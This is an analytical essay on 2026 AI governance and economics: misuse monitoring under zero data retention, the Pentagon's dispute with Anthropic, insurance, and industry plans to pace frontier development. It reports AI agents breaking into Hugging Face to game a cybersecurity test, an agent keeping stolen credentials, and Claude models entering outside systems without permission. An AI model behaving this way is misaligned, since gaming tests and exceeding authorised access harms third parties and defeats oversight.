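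The chairs want the United States to develop open-weight models that can compete with China's. Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A better American model could raise the safety standard for ordinary businesses if its developer tests it more thoroughly than Chinese developers test theirs. Amazon has a frontier safety policy, for example, while Z.ai had none in mid-2026. But Mistral had none either, so buying from a Western company doesn't guarantee stricter testing. A safer American model also wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese one or removing the American model's safeguards.

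## 2026: What business and government buyers asked for

In two disputes in 2026, large buyers pressed Anthropic to change its terms. Banks and other businesses objected to a safeguard against misuse, and the US military objected to two limits on how it could use Claude.

### What businesses check and pay for

Surveys such as Futurum Group's offer little evidence that businesses choose models for their safety. The features that sellers advertise to businesses, or charge extra for, are probably a better guide to what buyers want.

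OpenAI advertises its compliance credentials to business customers. These include a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects customers' data, and certificates for international standards on information security, privacy and AI management. The AI standard, ISO 42001, requires a company to have a process for handling the risks of AI, much as ISO 14001 does for environmental risks. It doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

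Some buyers pay for control over their data. OpenAI charges 10% more for newer models when a customer wants its data to stay in a particular region. Much of this demand probably comes from privacy law and promises buyers have made to their own customers. A law such as the GDPR can therefore influence AI developers through the companies that buy from them.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) suggests questions for buyers to ask, including what data the supplier keeps, whether anyone can read it and who holds the encryption keys. The questions all concern the buyer's own data, and none covers whether a stranger could use the same model to build a weapon.

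Buyers care about harm to outsiders when the outsiders could sue them. During 2023, Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to protect many business customers against copyright claims over their AI's output. Such a promise raises λ, the share of the harm that the developer pays for, and rivals matched the promise within months. But nobody is likely to sue a bank because a criminal misused the same model from another account, so the bank has little reason to ask for protection against that.

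### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many large businesses insist on zero data retention, a contract term under which the supplier discards each prompt and answer after processing them. The supplier can still screen every request, but only one at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes one kind of attack that this misses, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, 300 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of success. The attack would be easy to recognise if the supplier could examine all 300 together.

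On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. It required 30 days' retention of everything customers sent to or received from either model. Existing zero-retention agreements still applied to older models but not to these two. Automated systems would search the stored conversations for misuse, and a small group of approved staff could read flagged conversations.

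Customers objected quickly. Microsoft, which sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, reportedly limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, 2026). *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, pointed out that governments might gain access to data a supplier keeps for safety monitoring. Willing reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules.

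Anthropic had expected the retention rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it wrote that retention could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". The rule mainly protected third parties and inconvenienced paying customers, whom a rival could win by not adopting it. These conditions usually start a race to the bottom.

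### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

On August 19 OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), customers store their conversations on infrastructure they control, and automated systems search the conversations for patterns across related requests. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff don't see the conversation. The customer gets a fuller alert and can choose to share the conversation, for example to appeal.

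OpenAI's terms also let it withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, its staff may then read conversations that its systems have flagged.

On September 1 Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and temporarily exempted some customers from the 30-day rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen login details. Warnings go to the customer's security staff. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the warnings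 contain no prompts or answers and that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

| Design | Who stores the conversations | What the automated checks cover | Who can normally read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention before June | Nobody | One request at a time | Nobody at the supplier |
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or its cloud partner, for 30 days | Patterns across requests | Approved Anthropic staff |
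| OpenAI's design | The customer, or OpenAI using the customer's keys | Patterns across requests | The customer |
| Anthropic's new design | The customer | Patterns across requests | The customer |

The new designs are stricter than the old form of zero retention because they can detect an attack spread over many requests. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted about 50 organisations. Checks on single requests could easily miss that kind of activity.

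Compared with the June rule, however, the new designs remove most review by the developer's own staff. This matters little when the customer is the victim, since a bank has good reason to investigate a stolen password or an agent that breaks into its databases. The loss is more serious when the customer's managers are responsible for the misuse or profit from it, because the people who receive the warning may prefer to ignore it. Anthropic limits this risk by offering the arrangement only to eligible organisations, but a well-known company can still have a dishonest department.

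The exemption temporarily lowered the standard. From September, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention before the new monitoring was ready. Anthropic still screened their individual requests but no longer had the stored record it had called essential in August. The new system entered public beta in late November but did not yet support Microsoft's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention remains the default for its most capable models, and the company can withdraw the exemption if a customer misuses the models.

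Anthropic's announcement came 13 days after OpenAI's, so competition between them probably influenced the timing. But Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important, so customer pressure must have begun earlier. The ease of switching providers would have made that pressure harder to ignore.

Both companies kept or added checks across requests and changed who holds the data, although Anthropic could have dropped the monitoring along with the retention. In the formula for the private return, F is the margin lost from customers the rule inconvenienced. F was large under the June rule. The redesign reduced it and moved some of the cost to the customers, who pay their cloud provider for the storage. Competition therefore left businesses with better monitoring than they had in May, but less independent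 review than Anthropic had wanted in June. How well the monitoring works is still a credence quality, because the evidence comes from the companies that sell it.

### The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

The US military has used Claude since 2024 and at first pushed Anthropic towards stricter security. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes an 18-month vetting process that ended with permission to support top secret work. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

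That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding each time. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that lawmakers wrote surveillance laws without anticipating what AI can do. Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to block prohibited uses.

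In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable but that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said that otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk or use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without the company's restrictions.

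Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on March 3.

Vogel and Kagan observed that a large market can spread loose rules as well as strict ones. The Defense Department was using its buying power to loosen rules by requiring developers that wanted its business to give up restrictions on use. Most of the people those restrictions protect, such as Americans under surveillance, have no part in the purchase.

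The department also had a serious argument. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. In a democracy, elected officials and courts usually decide what the military may do, but a manufacturer can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it believes the product can't do safely. That reason supports Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons better than its restriction on surveillance, which depended more on a judgment about the law.

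### Two courts reach different answers

The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The department could choose another supplier, but it had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

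The government's conduct weakened its case. The day after the formal designation, an official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted model, in April, according to news reports that Lin cites. Lin concluded that the government did not genuinely fear sabotage.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation relied on a broader law from 2018. The majority read that law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work as the department needs, even with good intentions. They found that it covered Anthropic because the company uses training to shape how each new version of Claude behaves, even though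 it has no remote switch to turn Claude off.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

If the majority's reading stands, a developer might qualify as a supply chain risk for training a model to refuse certain military tasks, as well as for its contract terms, even if it does so openly. Developers that want government business would then have a reason to remove safeguards from the model itself.

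On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

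### What rivals accepted and what Anthropic lost

Under Hegseth's January order, OpenAI's deal with the department should allow any lawful use. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor that had just lost the business, so his description is weak evidence of how much protection the layer gives. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns is better evidence that rivals weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Hegseth also had an interest in saying so, but he could hardly have threatened to replace Claude if the department had no alternatives.

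One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions would mean for them. Anthropic told the court that the government's full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while the defence agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. By that estimate, the restrictions could cost Anthropic at least 20 times as much as losing the agreement. Most of the difference would come from customers who would have to leave even if they had no objection to Anthropic's own two restrictions.

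Anthropic's sales still grew strongly, with three times as many paying consumers in April as in January. But Lin suspended much of the government's action on March 26, so this growth doesn't show how the company would have done under the full boycott. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors the dispute could still lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

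A smaller developer might not have survived the same pressure. Anthropic had many other customers and a model that parts of the government still wanted. A company that depended on defence contracts, or whose model was easy to replace, would have had much more reason to agree.

### What insurers can and can't cover

Insurers could make a safeguard profitable even if customers never noticed it. Suppose an insurer expects monitoring to reduce claims against a developer by $10 million a year and lowers the developer's premium by that amount. A monitoring system that costs $6 million a year would then save the developer $4 million a year. This works only if the policy covers the harm and the insurer can estimate how much monitoring reduces it.

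In 2025 Lloyd's of London insurers began offering a policy, developed by the company Armilla, for businesses that face legal claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. An insurer can test such a tool beforehand and compare its later error rate with the test results. Other insurers are limiting their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover.

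Insuring against AI failures is difficult partly because many businesses depend on the same few models. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and rarely more than $130 million. But if all the companies use one model and would all suffer the loss from a single fault, there is a 1% chance that the insurer has to pay $10 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve and has to charge more.

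A catastrophe is even harder to insure, because insurers have no past claims to help them estimate its likelihood and the loss could be enormous. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be unable to cover one.

The developer couldn't pay for it either. A company worth $800 billion with $2 billion of insurance could pay for at most 16% of a $5 trillion disaster, even if it lost every case and sold everything it owned. The λ in the formula for the private return therefore falls as the disaster grows, so liability gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent the worst harms.

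American law requires nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers. Together these provide about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safeguards, which ordinary insurance does not. Such a fund would still fall far short of covering the largest losses, so governments would have to set standards directly for the risks that could cause them.

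### Which standards buyers reward, ignore and resist

Business buyers most clearly reward security and control over their data. They also have good reason to reward reliability, though many will accept a less reliable model if it is cheap enough. They don't necessarily oppose safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic says many of its customers understood why it wanted to retain data. But they resisted giving a supplier custody of confidential records, and became much more willing to accept monitoring once they could keep the records themselves.

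The Defense Department also wanted control, but changing where it stored its data would not have settled that dispute, because it objected to the restrictions themselves. A redesign can reduce a buyer's objections about cost or confidentiality, but it can't do much for a buyer that wants to do what a safeguard prevents.

Neither dispute involved a buyer asking a developer to test longer for catastrophic risks or to release models more slowly. Buyers may even want faster releases. Snowflake, a data company that helped design Anthropic's new system, praised it partly because customers could use the most capable models "from day one". Holding a model back for six months of extra tests would delay that access.

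## September to December 2026: Developers call for common limits on speed

Customers seldom ask an AI developer to slow down, so a limit on speed has to come from the developers themselves or from governments. During 2026 several developers said they wanted a limit that would bind their rivals too. In June Anthropic supported a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in multiple countries "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

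That month's break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, made the request more urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

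OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop even if its rivals don't, at least briefly and after an accident. Staying slower for months while rivals catch up would hurt it much more.

### What Amodei proposed

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a plan for AI developers to slow down together. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that more capable agents that behave as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He presents this as a worry, not a calculated forecast.

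His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices, its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
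- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense means that developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slower pace lasts only if each firm can soon see when another is cheating. Evaluators who work inside the companies could make that possible, which is a good reason to start with them.

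Amodei also thinks a delay would be more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act for long on their own, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from studying them. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a year of delay would reduce the risk.

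*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the international agreements Amodei has in mind, from most to least feasible. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could also agree to test models before release, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, or slow all AI development substantially. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

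### Replies from rivals, and a plan for a testing body

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He accepted that safety work would slow progress and thought it was still worth doing. He also welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Elon Musk also responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He gave up little by doing so, and xAI's safety grades were poor.

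OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an industry-funded standards body that would test models. It would resemble FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. FINRA can discipline firms because the law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. An AI body without similar legal backing could expel a careless developer but could not stop it from selling its models.

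The body would also have to assign testers itself to avoid the leniency of New York's garages. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports doubts about existing evaluators because some have close ties to the industry and share its investors or funders. She adds that models now reveal less about how they reach their answers, so even an independent evaluator with full access might miss a problem.

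### The case against a common slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg argues that competition and legal liability already reward safety, and some evidence supports him. Customers leave unreliable suppliers within months, and a developer whose agents damage someone else's computers can expect a lawsuit. If these pressures work, a common limit would delay useful products and add little safety. President Trump also opposes slowing down, and Mills reports that Trump and others point to civil or criminal liability for companies that fail to make their products safe.

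Delay could also lead to deaths by postponing medical treatments. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a year's delay led to 6 million such deaths and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, then on a simple count of lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of extra research would achieve that should accept the delay, but someone who thinks developers learn about safety mainly by releasing models may not.

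A uniform slowdown would also hold back careful and careless developers equally, so a company that solved a safety problem early could not move ahead any sooner. Jensen Huang said at the White House that safety and innovation don't conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that developers use, so it has an obvious interest in their continuing to buy them. Still, the risk of holding back careful developers is a good objection to a fixed speed for everyone. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's version of pacing, in which a developer could move on once evaluators confirmed that its model was safe.

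The incidents of 2026 are evidence against relying on competition and liability alone. OpenAI already faced both when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a similar testing incident. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that these incidents did little damage and that the companies reacted. But liability is weakest for the largest disasters, which no developer could pay for and which Amodei wants time to prevent.

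### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name he now prefers for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
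2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the measures into law. It contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

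| | Amodei's September plan | White House accord | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Embedded evaluators | An independent auditor or evaluator | Audits and embedded evaluators |
| Limit on speed | Developers agree on one, with government support | None | A legal limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier |
| Force | Anthropic binds itself and asks governments to bind others | Voluntary | Legislation |

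The accord therefore adopts the parts of Amodei's plan that rivals can accept without falling behind. A developer could have all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its computers allow, so Gan expects the accord not to slow the race. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". But Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

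The commitments could still be useful. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team would make such warnings harder to ignore. The accord sets no penalty, but the Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that falsely told the public it had these controls.

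### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic has taken the clearest steps. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's November essay, although it had promised to do so more than two weeks before the accord. In November it also postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. In the essay, Amodei proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The accord already covers much of the first three, but not the last two.

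OpenAI's record is more mixed. It promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as also wanting to pace development. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but delaying a share sale doesn't slow research. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and it announced products designed to let AI work more independently.

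These steps are consistent with a race to the top in outside scrutiny, since Anthropic moved first and OpenAI promised to follow within days. They are much weaker evidence that competition is leading developers to slow down. Anthropic's postponement is a real sacrifice, but six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

### Whether common rules protect the largest developers

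Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful developers in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he raises the issue of motive, observing that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down.

The charge is most convincing for requirements that cost every developer about the same. Suppose evaluators, auditors and a board committee cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $200 million. A rule that applied to both would protect the larger firm from competition, even if nobody intended that. The usual remedy is to exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

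A speed limit could help either the leader or its followers, depending on how lawmakers write it. Suppose a leader's models score 100 on some scale, a follower's score 80, and each normally gains 20 points a year. If a rule holds both to 10 points a year, the follower stays 20 points behind. If the rule applies only to models above 100, the follower reaches 100 after a year while the leader reaches 110, so the gap halves. Amodei's proposals concern frontier developers, which suggests the second kind of limit. That would reduce Anthropic's lead by an amount that depends on the details of the rule.

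Smaller firms have better grounds for suspicion in how the White House handled an earlier agreement. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed there to a voluntary system in which the government reviews frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the agreement and that smaller developers are unhappy. Companies that didn't take part may have to guess which models the system covers, which gives the large developers who did an advantage. The administration chose to keep the agreement secret, so the secrecy doesn't prove that those developers wanted to exclude anyone.

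Amodei answers the general accusation by pointing out that Anthropic has long asked for regulation despite being accused of trying to capture the regulators. His better answer is that Anthropic accepted evaluators before anyone required its rivals to, which raised its own costs first. Meta's opposition doesn't settle the matter, because a company that is behind has a commercial reason to resist any rule that might lock in the current ranking.

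### The dispute over antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement to delay better models might break that rule, so Amodei wants the government to give frontier developers waivers.

The blog Continuations argues that a joint slowdown would be good for every AI company, because businesses can't yet absorb what current models do and the cost of racing keeps rising. The argument is meant as encouragement, but it also shows why antitrust officials should be careful. In an invented example, three developers each earn $60 billion a year and spend $50 billion of it on better models. If they agree to halve that spending and keep their customers because no rival pulls ahead, each firm's yearly profit rises from $10 billion to $35 billion. They would want the agreement even if AI were safe, so their willingness to sign is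 poor evidence that it would protect the public.

Two cases from other industries show the difficulty. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court did not accept as a defence the claim that competition itself was harmful, which suggests that American courts would be unsympathetic to a private agreement on speed, however sincere. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A broad exemption from competition law could therefore be dangerous, since firms that meet to discuss a safety standard can agree to keep it low.

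In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks. Gomez also rejects rules that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write under an antitrust waiver. Altman replies that OpenAI can act without a waiver, and he is right about much of the agenda. A company can admit evaluators, publish its tests or lengthen its own reviews without any agreement with a rival.

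Under a common speed limit, each developer needs to know that the others will keep to it. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, as some supporters of federal AI bills might prefer. If it instead exempted developers' talks from antitrust law, it could limit the exemption to safety tests and pacing, exclude prices and customers, and require a public official to attend. The exemption should expire unless Congress renews it, so that firms have to show that it made AI safer.

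### Other ways to slow development

Some critics doubt that developers can slow down by agreement. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the cooperation this would require between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in present conditions. She suggests that governments hold AI companies responsible for more of the risk they create and limit the electricity, water and other resources available to data centres. Continuations proposes tracking advanced chips and inspecting data centres, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve models.

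Physical limits have the advantage that an inspector can count chips more easily than judge how fast a research team is progressing. But such limits also restrict harmless uses, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limiting firms' resources can make AI less safe when there are few competitors. Elham Tabassi of Brookings emphasizes the more basic need for scientifically valid tests. Without them, auditors and regulators cannot tell whether the time gained has made a model safer.

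Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too large to forgo, and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic was somewhat more open to stopping in June, when it supported a pause if developers in several countries joined. Amodei credits the White House with establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step towards the trust that either policy would need.

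### What Anthropic told investors

A company has to explain in its prospectus how it expects to beat its rivals, so the document is a useful check on what the company says about slowing down. Anthropic filed its own on October 26 and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) counts 90 pages on risk, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts that part at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. The length is weak evidence of caution, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

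In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. On his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to automate AI research, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is one commentator's summary, and he thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

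If he is right about the plan, Anthropic has told investors that it must pursue the kind of self-improvement that Amodei wrote should proceed "very carefully, if at all". The two statements are compatible, because a firm can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still race while none exists, as in the economic models. But the tension between them makes Amodei's appeal for a common rule more believable than any promise that Anthropic would hold back alone for long.

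Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to make it go faster. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance investors' interests against those of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of the board, and a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Pressure from financial commitments could be harder to resist. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's promised spending on computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. The payments fall over many years and sales are growing quickly, but a long slowdown that rivals didn't share could leave Anthropic paying for computers without the customers it expected.
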